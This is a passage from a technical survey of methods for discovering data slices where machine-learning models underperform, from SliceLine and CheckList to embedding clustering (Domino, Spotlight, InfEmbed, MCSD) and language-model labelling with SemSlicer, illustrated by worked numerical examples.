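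On the unaltered census data, the top five slices were married people (14,065 records), husbands (12,463), wives (1,406), and people with recorded capital gains of exactly 3,103 (94) or 4,386 (67). The husband and wife slices together cover almost the same people as the married slice. Slice Finder removes a slice that adds conditions to one already reported, but it keeps a slice that selects the same people through a different attribute. A high loss can also reflect the difficulty of the task. If about half of married people earn more than $50,000 and few unmarried people do, the married group will be harder for any model to predict.

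Searching a small sample of the data can save time without changing the result much. When Chung and colleagues searched 1/128 of the census data, the result had a relative accuracy of 0.88 compared with the full search.

### SliceLine and AutoSlicer

Sagadeeva and Boehm (2021), in *SliceLine*, object that Slice Finder can hide the most interesting slices by refusing to look inside those it has reported. SliceLine gives every slice a score and finds those with the highest scores, whether or not they overlap:

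score = w × (slice error rate ÷ overall error rate − 1) − (1 − w) × (size of the data ÷ size of the slice − 1)

The first part raises the score of slices with a high error rate, and the second lowers the score of small slices. The user sets the weight w, which was 0.95 in most of the experiments. With this weight, "country X and night" in the street photographs scores 3.35, "night" scores 1.70 and "country X" scores 0.52. The narrow slice that Slice Finder skipped therefore ranks first.

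SliceLine avoids examining every combination because adding a condition can only remove examples. For instance, "Country X and night" cannot contain more than the 200 photographs and 48 errors in "night". If the best possible score within those limits is too low to make the list, SliceLine discards the combination and any narrower combination built from it without looking at the data. It also discards slices below a minimum size, by default 1% of the data or 32 examples, whichever is larger.

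This pruning makes an exact search practical. SliceLine took at most 68 seconds on the census data, and it searched 192 million advertising records for combinations of up to six conditions in under 45 minutes on a computer cluster. On datasets with strongly correlated attributes, Sagadeeva and Boehm had to stop at three or four conditions. Kotsampougioukoglou and Tsoumakos reran the experiments and got matching results. Apache includes SliceLine in its open-source SystemDS software.

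The minimum size seriously limits the search for rare errors. One per cent of the advertising records is 1.9 million, so a failure affecting a million of them would never appear. A user can lower the minimum, but on some datasets this made the search more than ten times slower. SliceLine also has no significance test. Sagadeeva and Boehm argue that large minimum sizes and manual inspection make false discoveries unlikely, but this is less convincing when the minimum is only 32 examples.

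*AutoSlicer* (Liu, Rosen and Suganthan G. C., 2022) brought back significance tests and spread the calculations over many machines. It recalculates each performance difference on random resamples of the data to estimate how much the difference varies. Resampling also works for measures such as AUC, which are not simple averages over examples. Users can set a minimum slice size to save time. On a dataset of 3,621 electricity records, raising the minimum from 1 to 50 cut the number of slices examined by 58%.

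AutoSlicer also saves time by choosing which slices to refine first. It starts with the not-yet-significant slices that have the lowest p-values, assuming that these are more likely to contain a significant smaller slice. On census data, this strategy returned 374 slices in about an eighth of the computing time of an exhaustive search, which returned 303. Random resampling changes the results from run to run, so the higher count does not mean that the faster search was better.

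Liu and colleagues applied the same 1% threshold to each slice, however many they tested. Even if a model were equally good everywhere, 30,000 well-calibrated tests would flag 150 to 300 slices, depending on whether the 1% covers differences in one direction or both. The exhaustive search of the electricity data examined 30,000 slices and reported 317 after removing those contained in others. Many of the 317 could be chance results, so a developer would have to recheck them on fresh data.

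### Slicing functions for text

When a dataset doesn't label attributes such as negation or rare names, a programmer can often write a rule to detect them. A slicing function is a short program that returns whether an example belongs to a slice. *Robustness Gym* (Goel, Rajani and colleagues, 2021) collects such functions in a toolkit. Some select reviews shorter than 50 words, or sentences that contain words such as "not". Others calculate a score and select the examples within a range, such as the 10% of language-inference examples whose premise and hypothesis differ most in length. Errudite, an earlier interactive tool, also lets users explore subsets of text.

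In one three-hour session, Goel and colleagues used the toolkit to test a commercial sentiment classifier with a member of the Salesforce team that built it. The team was mainly worried about bias towards identity groups. The classifier did no worse than average on texts containing any of nine identity-related words, but it did up to 18% worse on some topics. Of the 172 slices they examined, 12 had significantly worse performance. Trying many rules that took little effort was useful here because the team's first suspicion did not lead to a failure.

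Goel and colleagues also used the toolkit to study the known weakness on rare entities in more detail. They grouped examples by how often the entity appears in Wikipedia and tested six systems that link names to Wikipedia entries. All six did substantially better on popular entities than on rare ones. On a second dataset, a simple rule that always chose the most popular candidate beat the commercial systems from Google, Microsoft and Amazon by at least 1.7 points. This suggests that those systems often returned the popular answer instead of using the context. Microsoft's system also scored 66.0% on sentences where every name had a capital letter, but 35.7% where none did.

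Robustness Gym stores each slice with a record of its data source and the functions that produced it, so another team can run exactly the same test on a new model. This is much harder with a category that someone formed while reading through errors.

### CheckList

A slicing function can only select sentences that are already in the test set. CheckList, by Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, creates new ones. It borrows from software testing the idea of checking a program's behaviour without looking inside it. The user works through a table with language abilities, such as negation and understanding names, as rows and three types of test as columns:

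- A minimum functionality test uses simple examples with known answers.
- An invariance test makes a change that should not affect the answer, such as replacing one city with another in a tweet about an airline.
- A directional expectation test makes a change that should move the answer in a known direction. Adding "You are lame." to a tweet should not make its predicted sentiment more positive.

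Templates produce many examples at once. To test negation, a user might write "I {NEGATION} {POS_VERB} the {THING}." and fill the slots as follows:

| Slot | Values |
|---|---|
| NEGATION | didn't, can't say I |
| POS_VERB | love, like |
| THING | food, flight, service |

This gives 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 sentences, from "I didn't love the food" to "I can't say I like the service". A model should label all of them negative, so one that gets three wrong has a failure rate of 25%. Google's sentiment service failed on 76.4% of the sentences from the full version of this template.

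Ribeiro and colleagues tested three commercial services in November 2019, along with the research models BERT and RoBERTa. All five systems are now far out of date, so the failure rates are of historical interest.

| Test | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The food is not poor." | 18.8% | 54.2% | 29.4% | 13.2% | 2.6% |
| "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." | 100% | 90.4% | 100% | 84.8% | 7.2% |
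| Changing a place name | 7.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% | 7.6% | 6.4% |

The first two rows cover many sentences of the same form as the example. BERT's results also show that a simple slicing rule can miss a failure. BERT scored 91.5% on the sentences containing negation in an ordinary test set, close to its overall 92.7%, so a slice defined as "contains negation" would have shown little sign of a problem. BERT failed only on particular forms of negation, and a useful rule would have had to select those forms.

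Another test exposed a stereotype in a question-answering version of BERT. Given sentences such as "John is not a doctor, Mary is", it wrongly chose the man as the doctor 89.1% of the time. When the man was the doctor instead, it was wrong only 3.2% of the time.

CheckList also helped people who already tested their models carefully. In a five-hour session, the team behind Microsoft's sentiment service found many new bugs, even though it already had its own benchmark for negation. In another experiment, 18 language-processing practitioners spent two hours testing a model that detects duplicate questions. Those without help found an average of 2.2 bugs worth fixing, those with a list of abilities to test found 5.5, and those with the list and the template tools found 6.2. The list clearly helped, but with only six people in each group, the difference between 5.5 and 6.2 is weak evidence that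 the template tools helped further.

*AutoTestForge* (2025) reports that later researchers adapted CheckList to translation, clinical text and other languages, and that templates are complicated to design. *Test It Before You Trust It* (Racharak, 2025) discusses CheckList as a forerunner of tests for language models that learn a task from examples in the prompt.

A failure rate on a template, like one on the HANS sentences, does not predict the error rate in ordinary use. Passing is also weak evidence that a model behaves well. The commercial services correctly treated sentences such as "I am a black woman" as neutral, but Ribeiro and colleagues warn that the services may still be unfair, though not enough to fail this simple test.

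### Attributes nobody recorded

An exact search such as SliceLine's guarantees that, within the attributes and limits a user chooses, no qualifying slice scores higher than those it returns. Reading errors by hand offers no such guarantee. However, the guarantee doesn't cover characteristics missing from the data. The chest X-ray labels did not record drains, so no search of those labels could have returned "collapsed lung without a drain". At best, it could have found a recorded attribute that happened to correlate with the absence of a drain.

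Slicing by a recorded attribute may miss a failure if the attribute's values are too coarse. AutoSlicer's experiments kept the 100 most common values of each attribute and merged the rest, so a failure confined to one rare value could go unnoticed in the large merged group. Similarly, an age range that combines infants with older children can hide a failure in infants.

Written rules miss cases their writers did not anticipate. A search for "not" and "never" misses "I wish it was good", an implied negation that Microsoft's team thought of during its CheckList session. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2024) uses language models to label examples that fit a description too subtle for a programmed rule.

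In *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions*, Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues (2025) fill in missing image attributes automatically. Safety experts first choose the attributes that matter, such as a pedestrian's age or how much of the body is hidden. CLIP, a model that compares images with text, then assigns the values, and SliceLine searches the resulting table.

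Mistakes in the assigned values can hide a failure. Suppose only half the photographs that CLIP marks as "country X and night" belong in that slice. If the detector is wrong on 40% of the photographs that belong and 4.4% of those that don't, the measured error rate for the slice is about 22% instead of 40%. Gannamaneni and colleagues correct for this using estimates of CLIP's accuracy, but their simplest correction assumes that the detector does equally well whether or not CLIP labels a photograph correctly. Their experiments indicate that this is not always true. Both models can fail on a dark or partly hidden pedestrian, so the photographs that CLIP wrongly leaves out of a slice may be the ones on which the detector does worst.

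## Finding slices by clustering embeddings

An embedding can reflect characteristics that the labels do not record, so Oakden-Rayner and colleagues could partly separate X-rays with and without chest drains by running k-means on the embeddings. Newer methods also group examples by their embeddings, and most use the model's mistakes to help form the groups.

Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, describe these methods as combinations of three choices:

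1. Choose a representation. It can come from inside the model under test, usually its last hidden layer, or from a separate model such as CLIP.
2. Reduce the number of dimensions, if at all. Principal component analysis (PCA) keeps the directions in which the data vary most. UMAP and similar techniques try to keep neighbours together, at the cost of distorting longer distances.
3. Group the examples, using their positions and usually some measure of error.

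### Why plain k-means can miss an error slice

Suppose a detector processes 100 photographs of stop signs, and each photograph's embedding has only two numbers. The first is 0 by day and 6 by night, and the second is 0 without snow and 2 with snow. The detector misses every snowy sign and finds all the others.

| | Photographs | Position | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day, no snow | 40 | (0, 0) | 0 |
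| Night, no snow | 40 | (6, 0) | 0 |
| Day, snow | 10 | (0, 2) | 10 |
| Night, snow | 10 | (6, 2) | 10 |

K-means looks for clusters that minimise the total squared distance from each point to its cluster's centre. For two clusters, this total is 64 if they separate day from night and 900 if they separate snow from no snow, so k-means splits the photographs by time of day. Each cluster has 10 errors in 50 photographs, the same 20% error rate as the whole set, so an investigator comparing the two clusters would find nothing wrong.

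One remedy is to add a third coordinate that equals some weight w for errors and 0 for correct answers. The total for the day–night split then rises to 64 + 16w², because each of its clusters mixes errors with correct answers, while the total for the snow split stays at 900. K-means switches to the snow split once w exceeds about 7.2, but with a weight of 1 it still produces the day–night split. When Eyuboglu and colleagues appended the loss to real embeddings and clustered the result, they often missed the error slices, probably because one extra number has little effect on distances computed from hundreds.

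Running k-means with four clusters would also work here, since each row of the table would become a cluster. But real photographs vary in so many ways that the number of combinations soon becomes unmanageable, as it does with recorded attributes.

Using errors to form the groups can make a model look worse on a slice than it is. Plumb and colleagues give the example of a model that correctly classifies 90% of the pictures of zebras with people. A method could return only the 10% it gets wrong, which would suggest an accuracy of zero on all such pictures. Giving errors a very large weight can also put unrelated mistakes in one cluster just because they are all mistakes. The error rate of a returned group is therefore a poor estimate of the error rate on the slice it seems to represent, so the investigator has to measure the slice's error rate on fresh examples.

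### How Domino balances position and error

Domino combines embedding position and prediction error in one statistical model. Eyuboglu and colleagues assume that every example belongs to one of several hidden slices, and that each slice has its own typical location in the embedding, mix of true labels and mix of predictions.

1. Embed each image with CLIP, whose developers trained it on 400 million pairs of images and text. If the embeddings have more than about 256 numbers, reduce them to 128 with PCA.
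2. Fit a mixture model with 25 slices to the embeddings, labels and predictions.
3. Keep the slices in which the predictions differ most from the labels.
4. Find a phrase that describes each one.

Fitting the model means choosing the slices that maximise this log-likelihood:

ℓ = Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(Sⱼ) × P(zᵢ | Sⱼ) × P(yᵢ | Sⱼ)^γ × P(ŷᵢ | Sⱼ)^γ

Here zᵢ is the embedding of example i, yᵢ its label and ŷᵢ the model's prediction. P(Sⱼ) is the share of the data in slice j. P(zᵢ | Sⱼ) is a Gaussian distribution with its own centre and a separate spread in each dimension. The last two terms are the proportions of each label and each prediction within the slice. The exponent γ controls how much the labels and predictions count relative to the embedding.

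Domino fits the model by expectation-maximisation, which alternates between two calculations until the likelihood stops improving:

- Expectation: for each example, calculate the probability that it belongs to each slice. This is proportional to the product inside the inner sum.
- Maximisation: recalculate every slice's size, centre, spread and proportions, weighting each example by those probabilities.

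This procedure can produce different slices depending on where it starts. Domino starts with slices that each come almost entirely from one cell of the confusion matrix, such as the false negatives. When Eyuboglu and colleagues started from k-means clusters of the embeddings instead, the resulting slices mixed errors with correct predictions.

The stop-sign example shows how γ affects which slices Domino finds. Suppose the photographs scatter around the four positions with a standard deviation of 0.5 in each direction, and Domino models only two slices. The positions and slice sizes favour the day–night split by about 98 units of log-likelihood. The predictions favour the snow split by about 50γ, because they are identical within each snow slice. The labels make no difference, since every photograph shows a stop sign. The snow split therefore has the higher log-likelihood once γ exceeds about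 2. Eyuboglu and colleagues set γ to 10 in their experiments, and advise users to lower it if the slices seem incoherent and raise it if the model does not underperform on them.

To pick the worst slices, Domino takes the absolute difference between the proportions of predictions and labels for each class and adds these up. The snowy slice scores 2, the maximum, because all its labels are "stop sign" and none of its predictions are. A slice with only false positives and false negatives, in equal numbers, would score 0 even though every prediction was wrong. The ranking therefore works only if most slices contain mainly one kind of error, which Domino's starting point encourages.

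CLIP places text in the same space as images, and Domino uses this to describe a slice. It averages the embeddings in the slice to get a prototype, subtracts the prototype of the slice's most common class, and returns the phrase whose embedding has the highest dot product with the result. Suppose the space had only two dimensions, one for stop signs and one for snow:

| | Stop sign | Snow |
|---|---|---|
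| Slice prototype | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Class prototype | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Difference | 0 | 0.4 |

The phrase "stop sign", at (1, 0), would score 0.9 against the original slice prototype, and "snow", at (0, 1), would score 0.6. After the subtraction, "stop sign" scores 0 and "snow" scores 0.4, so Domino returns "snow".

The phrases come from a list the user prepares in advance. For ImageNet, Eyuboglu and colleagues put each of the 10,000 most frequent words on English Wikipedia into the template "a photo of". For chest X-rays, they used 159,830 pieces of text from doctors' reports. Domino always returns the best match on the list, even if nothing on it fits. The phrase describes how the slice differs from its class, and that difference may not be why the model fails.

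Domino needs only a model's predictions, so it works on commercial models without access to their internals. Getting a suitable embedding can be harder, because CLIP is likely to represent specialist images such as X-rays poorly. Eyuboglu and colleagues had to train a replacement on 89,651 pairs of X-rays and reports.

### GEORGE and Spotlight

Two earlier methods, GEORGE and Spotlight, use the last hidden layer of the model under test. Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020) explain why in *No Subclass Left Behind*. A classifier's answer depends only on that layer's output, so if two subclasses had the same distribution there, the model would be equally accurate on both. A difference in accuracy therefore means that the subclasses are at least partly separable. Separable groups can still be hard to find. For example, k-means does not split the stop signs by snow, even though snow separates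 them perfectly.

GEORGE uses UMAP to reduce the dimension of a model's hidden-layer activations, then clusters each class separately. It chooses the number of clusters by the silhouette score, which is high when examples are much closer to their own cluster than to the next nearest. Sohoni and colleagues found that k-means and ordinary Gaussian mixtures often missed small clusters, even well-separated ones, and that these were often the rare subclasses on which the model did badly. GEORGE therefore also divides each class more finely, keeps the small clusters that the coarser clustering missed, and filters out those that seem spurious. It then trains a new model to do as well as possible on the cluster where it does worst.

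Because GEORGE clusters within classes, it cannot return a group that spans several of them. Spotlight, which d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues (2021), in *The Spotlight*, introduced, can do so. It looks for one region of the hidden layer where the average loss is high, and leaves the rest of the data ungrouped. Each example gets a weight that depends on its distance from the centre of the spotlight:

weight kᵢ = max(1 − τ × distance², 0)

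If τ is 0.25, an example at the centre has a weight of 1, one at distance 1 has a weight of 0.75, and any at distance 2 or beyond has a weight of 0. Spotlight adjusts the centre and τ to maximise the weighted average loss, Σkᵢℓᵢ ÷ Σkᵢ, while keeping the total weight above a minimum S. Without that minimum, the spotlight could shrink to the single example with the highest loss. The spotlight starts wide enough to cover all the data and gradually narrows. To find another region, Spotlight reduces the losses of the examples it has already highlighted and repeats the search.

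With S set to 10, Spotlight could centre on the snowy day photographs, where every answer is wrong, and then find the snowy night photographs on its second search. A person would have to notice that the two groups belong together.

Requiring many neighbouring errors helps filter out isolated bad labels. D'Eon and colleagues ran Spotlight on a sentiment classifier for Amazon reviews and found a group of Spanish reviews, which the English-trained model consistently called negative. The individual reviews with the highest losses were almost all mislabelled. On ImageNet, Spotlight found a group containing many kinds of tools that the model could not tell apart. GEORGE's clustering step failed on the same dataset because it had to divide classes of only 50 images.

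Spotlight may group false positives and false negatives together because they can have the same loss, even though they usually need different explanations. Eyuboglu and colleagues designed Domino to avoid this problem.

### Barlow and PlaneSpot

Barlow, introduced in *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction* (Singla, Nushi and colleagues, 2020), finds rules rather than regions. It uses features from a separate image classifier trained to resist small, deliberately misleading changes to an image. People can interpret the features of such "robust" models more easily than those of ordinary ones.

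For each class, Barlow selects the 20 features that carry the most information about whether the model under test is wrong. It then trains a decision tree on them, at most three levels deep, to predict the errors. Each path through the tree is a short rule, such as "feature 1456 is below 0.3641". Barlow reports the paths whose error rate and share of all errors exceed the user's thresholds. To work out what a feature represents, a person looks at the images in which it is strongest, heatmaps of the relevant regions, and versions of the images altered to amplify it.

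Singla and colleagues used Barlow on a standard ImageNet classifier that misclassified 30.9% of purse images. Feature 1456 appeared to respond to buckles. When its activation was below a threshold, the error rate was 41.8%, and these images accounted for 64.1% of the errors. This implies that they made up about 47% of the purse images and that the model misclassified only 21% of the others. The difference does not prove that missing buckles cause the errors, since purses without buckles may differ in other ways. The analysis also used training images, because ImageNet has about 1,300 of them per class and only 50 validation images, so the rule would have to be checked on new images of purses.

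PlaneSpot finds slices by clustering. Plumb and colleagues reduce the model's last hidden layer to two dimensions with scvis, a technique originally used to identify cell types, and rescale both coordinates to between 0 and 1. They add a third coordinate, the model's confidence in the correct class multiplied by a weight w. They then fit Gaussian mixtures with different numbers of clusters and choose among them using the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters.

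This resembles appending the loss to a full embedding, which failed when Eyuboglu and colleagues tried it. With only two other coordinates, however, the error signal has much more influence on the clusters. The drawback is that a two-dimensional map must discard a lot of information, possibly including the characteristic that defines the slice.

PlaneSpot ranks clusters by their error rate multiplied by their number of errors. A cluster with 10 errors in 20 images scores 5, while one with 30 errors in 150 scores 6 and ranks higher. Barlow multiplies the error rate by the group's share of all errors, which ranks groups from the same class in the same order as PlaneSpot's score would. Both rankings can place a small, severe failure below a larger, milder one.

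### Grouping errors by their training examples

A model can get two similar-looking photographs wrong for different reasons. In *Error Discovery by Clustering Influence Embeddings*, Wang, Adebayo and colleagues (2023) want the errors in a slice to be "wrong for the same reason", and they look for that reason in the training data. Their method, InfEmbed, groups test examples together when the same training examples affect them in similar ways.

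It relies on influence functions, which estimate how much the loss on a test example would change if developers removed one training example and retrained the model. The formula is:

influence of z′ on z = ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

∇L is the gradient, which describes how the loss on an example changes with each of the model's parameters, and H describes how the loss curves around the parameters' final values. A test example has one influence value for every training example, so with a million training examples it has a million values. InfEmbed compresses these into a much shorter embedding, chosen so that the dot product of two examples' embeddings approximates the influence of one on the other. It then runs k-means on the embeddings.

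InfEmbed uses plain k-means but doesn't need to weight errors, because the gradient already contains the error. Wang and colleagues show this for the case of using only the model's last layer. The similarity of two examples is then the dot product of their last-layer representations times the dot product of their margins, where a margin is the true label minus the predicted probabilities.

Suppose a classifier has two classes and the first is correct. If the classifier gives that class a probability of 0.1, the margin is (0.9, −0.9), and if it gives it 0.9, the margin is (0.1, −0.1). The dot product of the margins is 1.62 for two such errors in the same class, 0.18 for an error and a correct answer in that class, and −1.62 for a false positive and a false negative. Clustering therefore tends to group errors of the same kind on similar images.

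Users who don't know how many clusters to ask for can use a variant called InfEmbed-Rule. They specify the kind of group they want, such as one with more than 25 examples and accuracy below 50%. The algorithm splits the data repeatedly until it finds such groups or the pieces become too small. Like Slice Finder, it does not split a group further once it qualifies.

InfEmbed requires the training data and full access to the model, which rules out most commercial systems. Estimating H takes most of the computing time, while clustering takes very little. The examples in a slice share a pattern of influence, but a person may not be able to say what they have in common.

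### Optimising loss and coherence together

Most of these methods pursue coherence indirectly, by grouping nearby points. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (Yu, Zou and colleagues, 2025; presented at AAAI 2026) measures coherence and makes it part of the objective. It uses the common assumption that images lie on a curved surface, or manifold, within the embedding space. The straight-line distance between two images can then be misleading, just as the distance between two cities straight through the Earth is a poor guide to how far you would travel between them.

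Their algorithm, MCSD, approximates the surface by linking each example to its k nearest neighbours. The manifold compactness of a slice is the number of links between its members divided by the number of members. With k = 10, a compactness of 8 means that, on average, eight of a member's ten nearest neighbours are also in the slice.

MCSD gives each example a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1 and chooses the weights that maximise:

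Σᵢ wᵢℓᵢ + λ Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢwⱼqᵢⱼ

Here ℓᵢ is the loss on example i, and qᵢⱼ is 1 if j is among the nearest neighbours of i and 0 otherwise. The weights may add up to at most a share α of the data, and the examples with the highest weights become the slice. To find another slice, the user removes the first one and runs the algorithm again.

The parameter λ sets how much each link adds to the total. If λ is 1 and all the current members of a slice have a weight of 1, an isolated mistake with a loss of 3 would add 3. A correct answer with a loss of 0.1 would add 10.1 if it had five neighbours in the slice and was also among the neighbours of each. MCSD may therefore include correct answers surrounded by errors and leave out a serious but isolated error. This makes sense when looking for a pattern, but the worst individual errors still need to be read separately.

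On photographs of blond people from CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, Yu and colleagues' method, MCSD, found a slice with a compactness of 8.09, compared with 6.07 for Domino. MCSD has an advantage in this comparison because it optimises compactness. The images are more persuasive evidence, since all those sampled from MCSD's slice showed men, compared with just over half of those from Domino's.

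MCSD needs an embedding and the model's loss on each example, but not class probabilities, so it also works for tasks such as locating pedestrians in a street scene. It is slower than the alternatives. On 16,811 faces it took 171 seconds, compared with 26 for Domino, but both times are short next to the time a person needs to inspect the results.

### Grouping errors by mistaken concepts

*CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, ICML 2026) presents a method that works only with concept bottleneck models. These models first predict concepts that people can understand, such as a bird's size and bill colour, and then predict the class from those concepts alone. An investigator can intervene by changing a predicted concept and seeing how the final answer changes.

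CB-SLICE looks only at held-out examples that the model got wrong, and proceeds in three stages.

1. For each class, find the concepts that most affect the model's answers. CB-SLICE sets each concept to absent and then to present, measures how far the predicted class probabilities move, and averages the two changes using the model's own probability for the concept.
2. Cluster the errors by their values on these concepts with a Gaussian mixture. Extra terms in the objective favour slices whose members share both the same true concepts and the same predicted ones.
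3. Intervene on the concepts again, this time measuring how much each change alters the probability that an example belongs to its slice. The concepts with the largest effect become the slice's explanation.

Because of the averaging in its first stage, CB-SLICE could underrate a concept that the model usually gets confidently wrong. For example, if a model is 99% sure that a bird is medium-sized and is wrong, correcting the mistake might reverse its answer, but the average gives that change a weight of only 1%.

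For example, in Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, CB-SLICE found a group of land birds that the model had classified as water birds. Its explanation included the wrongly predicted concept "medium size". About 94% of the medium-sized birds in the data are water birds, so this mistake makes the model more likely to predict the wrong class. The background alone cannot explain the errors, because the model correctly classified about 80% of land birds on water.

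Sometimes a model predicts every concept in an explanation correctly and still gets the class wrong. Konforti and colleagues attribute this to combinations of concepts that are rare in training. They trained a model to add two handwritten digits, and coloured 90% of the images of two 1s red. Only 25 of the 3,775 training examples were uncoloured images of two 1s, and the model recognised both digits in such images but gave the wrong sum. To fix this, a developer would need more of these images rather than a better digit recogniser.

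These explanations are more specific than a phrase from Domino, but they require a concept bottleneck model and a complete, accurate set of concept labels to train it. For Waterbirds, the labels covered 112 bird attributes and four kinds of background. If nobody had listed the backgrounds, CB-SLICE's explanations could not have included them. Searches of recorded attributes have the same limitation.

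A developer whose product uses an ordinary network could train a concept bottleneck model just to look for failures, but the two may fail differently. On water birds photographed over land, Konforti and colleagues' ordinary network was right 75% of the time, while their two concept bottleneck models were right 48% and 64% of the time. There were only 44 such images, so the exact figures are uncertain. CB-SLICE also leaves out correct answers, so the error rate can't be calculated from the size of a slice.

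### Choosing the settings without knowing the answer

All these methods need test data with correct labels. They differ in what else they require and in what they leave to the user.

| Method | What else it needs | Main choices |
|---|---|---|
| Domino | Predictions, an embedding shared by images and text, a list of phrases | γ, number of slices |
| GEORGE | The model's last hidden layer | Few, because it sets the number of clusters itself |
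| Spotlight | Last hidden layer, losses | Minimum size |
| Barlow | Predictions, a robust image model, a person to interpret features | Tree depth, thresholds for reporting |
| PlaneSpot | Last hidden layer, confidence | w |
| InfEmbed | Training data, gradients | Number of clusters, or a rule |
| MCSD | Losses, an embedding | λ, slice size, number of neighbours |
| CB-SLICE | A concept bottleneck model, concept labels | Number of slices, weight on shared concept errors |

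The choice of embedding can matter as much as the clustering algorithm. Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino with several embeddings on image classifiers that had known error slices. They measured precision-at-10, the share of a discovered slice's ten top-ranked examples that belong to the true slice. CLIP did no better than BiT, an embedding trained only on images, but both beat the classifier's own last layer by nearly 15 percentage points.

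This does not contradict Sohoni and colleagues' argument that the last layer must partly separate a failing subclass, because that argument only concerns separation from the rest of the class. If a model has never learned to recognise a rare subclass, its last layer may place those examples on the wrong side of the decision boundary, among its other mistakes. The classifier's own layer was much more competitive when the failure came from a misleading cue, presumably because a model that relies on a cue has to represent it. With either kind of embedding, clustering can only find slices whose defining characteristic the embedding retains.

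The number of clusters is hard to choose because the usual criteria measure how well the data separate into groups, not whether the model fails on those groups. If there are too few clusters, a small slice gets merged into a larger group, and if there are too many, some will have a high error rate by chance. The number can also vary a lot with the criterion. Eyuboglu and colleagues modelled 25 slices with Domino, but when Konforti and colleagues chose the number by silhouette score, they got between 2 and 14. For CB-SLICE, they suggest adding slices until the objective stops improving. On the digit sums, it stopped improving at between 5 and 10 slices, about where the recovery of the known slices also levelled off, but that is a single artificial dataset.

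Spotlight and MCSD take a slice size instead of a number of clusters, which limits what users can learn from them about rare errors. D'Eon and colleagues tried spotlights covering between 0.1% and 10% of the data. They found the smallest too selective to show a pattern and the largest too broad, and settled on 2% for images and 5% for other data. In a test set of 10,000 images, a 2% spotlight has a total weight of at least 200, so a slice of 20 images could make up at most a tenth of that weight. On blond faces, the smallest slices Yu and colleagues tried, at 0.5% of the data, had a compactness of only 1, compared with about 8 at 5%.

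The advice for setting Domino's weight on errors depends on the user's judgement of whether a slice looks coherent. Yu and colleagues propose a more repeatable way to choose λ. They find a slice in one half of the validation data, apply it to the other half, and pick the λ that gives the highest compactness, as long as accuracy on the slice is at least 15 points below overall accuracy. Using the second half guards against slices that exist only in the data used to find them. The procedure cannot show that a person would see a common theme in the slice, because compactness depends entirely on the embedding.

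A user could also tune a method on models with planted failures, as Plumb and colleagues did before comparing methods, and hope the best settings carry over to the real model. Their results suggest that no single setting will be enough. Two minimum sizes for Spotlight did almost equally well on average, but differed considerably in how well they found slices with broader or narrower definitions. Running a method at several settings may therefore reveal more failures, but the user would have more groups to inspect and more false alarms to rule out on new data.

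## Using language models to propose, describe and label failure patterns

Clustering can group similar mistakes, but someone still has to work out what the examples in a group have in common and whether the model also does badly on similar examples. Language models can now do much of this work, which consists of three separate jobs.

| Job | What the language model receives | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
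| Proposing | A model's errors, or only the task and some sample data | A failure hypothesis, such as "the classifier wrongly flags comments about Muslims" |
| Describing | A group of examples that another method found | A phrase or sentence that fits the group |
| Labelling | A hypothesis and a dataset | Every example that fits the hypothesis |

Domino describes failure patterns in a simple way, by ranking phrases from a prepared list. A poor proposal wastes only the time needed to test it, but a developer who relies on a poor description may collect the wrong data. Poor labels do the most damage because they distort the test that should expose poor proposals and descriptions.

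### Labelling a whole dataset

Yang and colleagues built SemSlicer to find every text that fits a criterion, even one that is hard to write as a rule. In the 20 most popular text projects on ZenoHub, a website for sharing model evaluations, almost every slice came from existing annotations or a simple program, such as one that measures text length. Simple rules often fail when the slice depends on meaning. In a set of hotel reviews, a search for the word "location" found only 6% of the reviews about location. A longer pattern, which the team wrote after reading 30% of those reviews, still found only 65%.

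SemSlicer works as follows:

1. The user enters a criterion, such as "Muslim", and a dataset.
2. SemSlicer turns the criterion into a yes-or-no question, using either a template ("Is the text related to Muslim?") or GPT-4 Turbo. A person can edit the question.
3. It sorts the texts into eight clusters, takes one text from each, and has GPT-4 Turbo answer the question for these eight.
4. It gives the question and the eight answered examples to a smaller, cheaper model, Flan-T5-XXL, which answers the question for every text in the dataset. The texts that get a "yes" form the slice.

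The team tested SemSlicer on 26 slices from four datasets. They already knew which texts belonged to each slice, so they could measure accuracy with the F1 score, 2PR ÷ (P + R), where precision P is the share of selected texts that belong to the slice and recall R is the share of the slice that SemSlicer selected.

| Setup | Average F1 | Cost per slice of a 6,000-comment dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Template question, no examples | 63.0% | $0.26 |
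| Eight examples with GPT-4 Turbo's answers | 71.6% | $1.69 |
| The same, plus a person's help with the question | 75.9% | $9.56 |

Crowd workers would have cost an estimated $432 for the same job. Both language models are now old, so current ones would probably do better.

Results on rare slices were much weaker than the averages. With the eight examples, F1 averaged 85% on a hate-speech test where each slice made up 12% to 15% of the data, but 57% on a set of online comments where each made up 0.5% to 2.9%. Suppose 60 of 6,000 comments belong to a slice, and the labelling model recognises 90% of them but also accepts 2% of the other comments. It will return 54 comments that belong and about 119 that don't, for a precision of 31%. At the same rates, precision would be 95% for a slice of 1,800 comments.

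Yang and colleagues reread 40 comments that SemSlicer had wrongly included, according to crowd workers' labels, and decided that 24 of them belonged. Some mentioned "scripture" or "church", for example, without naming Christians. SemSlicer's true precision is therefore probably higher than reported, although the team was judging its own tool and chose the comments from four slices with especially low precision.

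Imperfect labels can still be good enough to detect a failure. On seven of the 26 slices, the model under test did significantly worse than on the whole dataset. SemSlicer's versions of the slices revealed all seven, with one false alarm, but sometimes understated how much worse the model did. On comments that refer to gay people, a toxicity classifier's accuracy was 10.7 points below average, but only 5.7 points below on SemSlicer's version of the slice. The team also used only the eight largest of the 23 groups that crowd workers had labelled in the comments, so the result provides little evidence about rarer groups.

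### Why a test needs the complete slice

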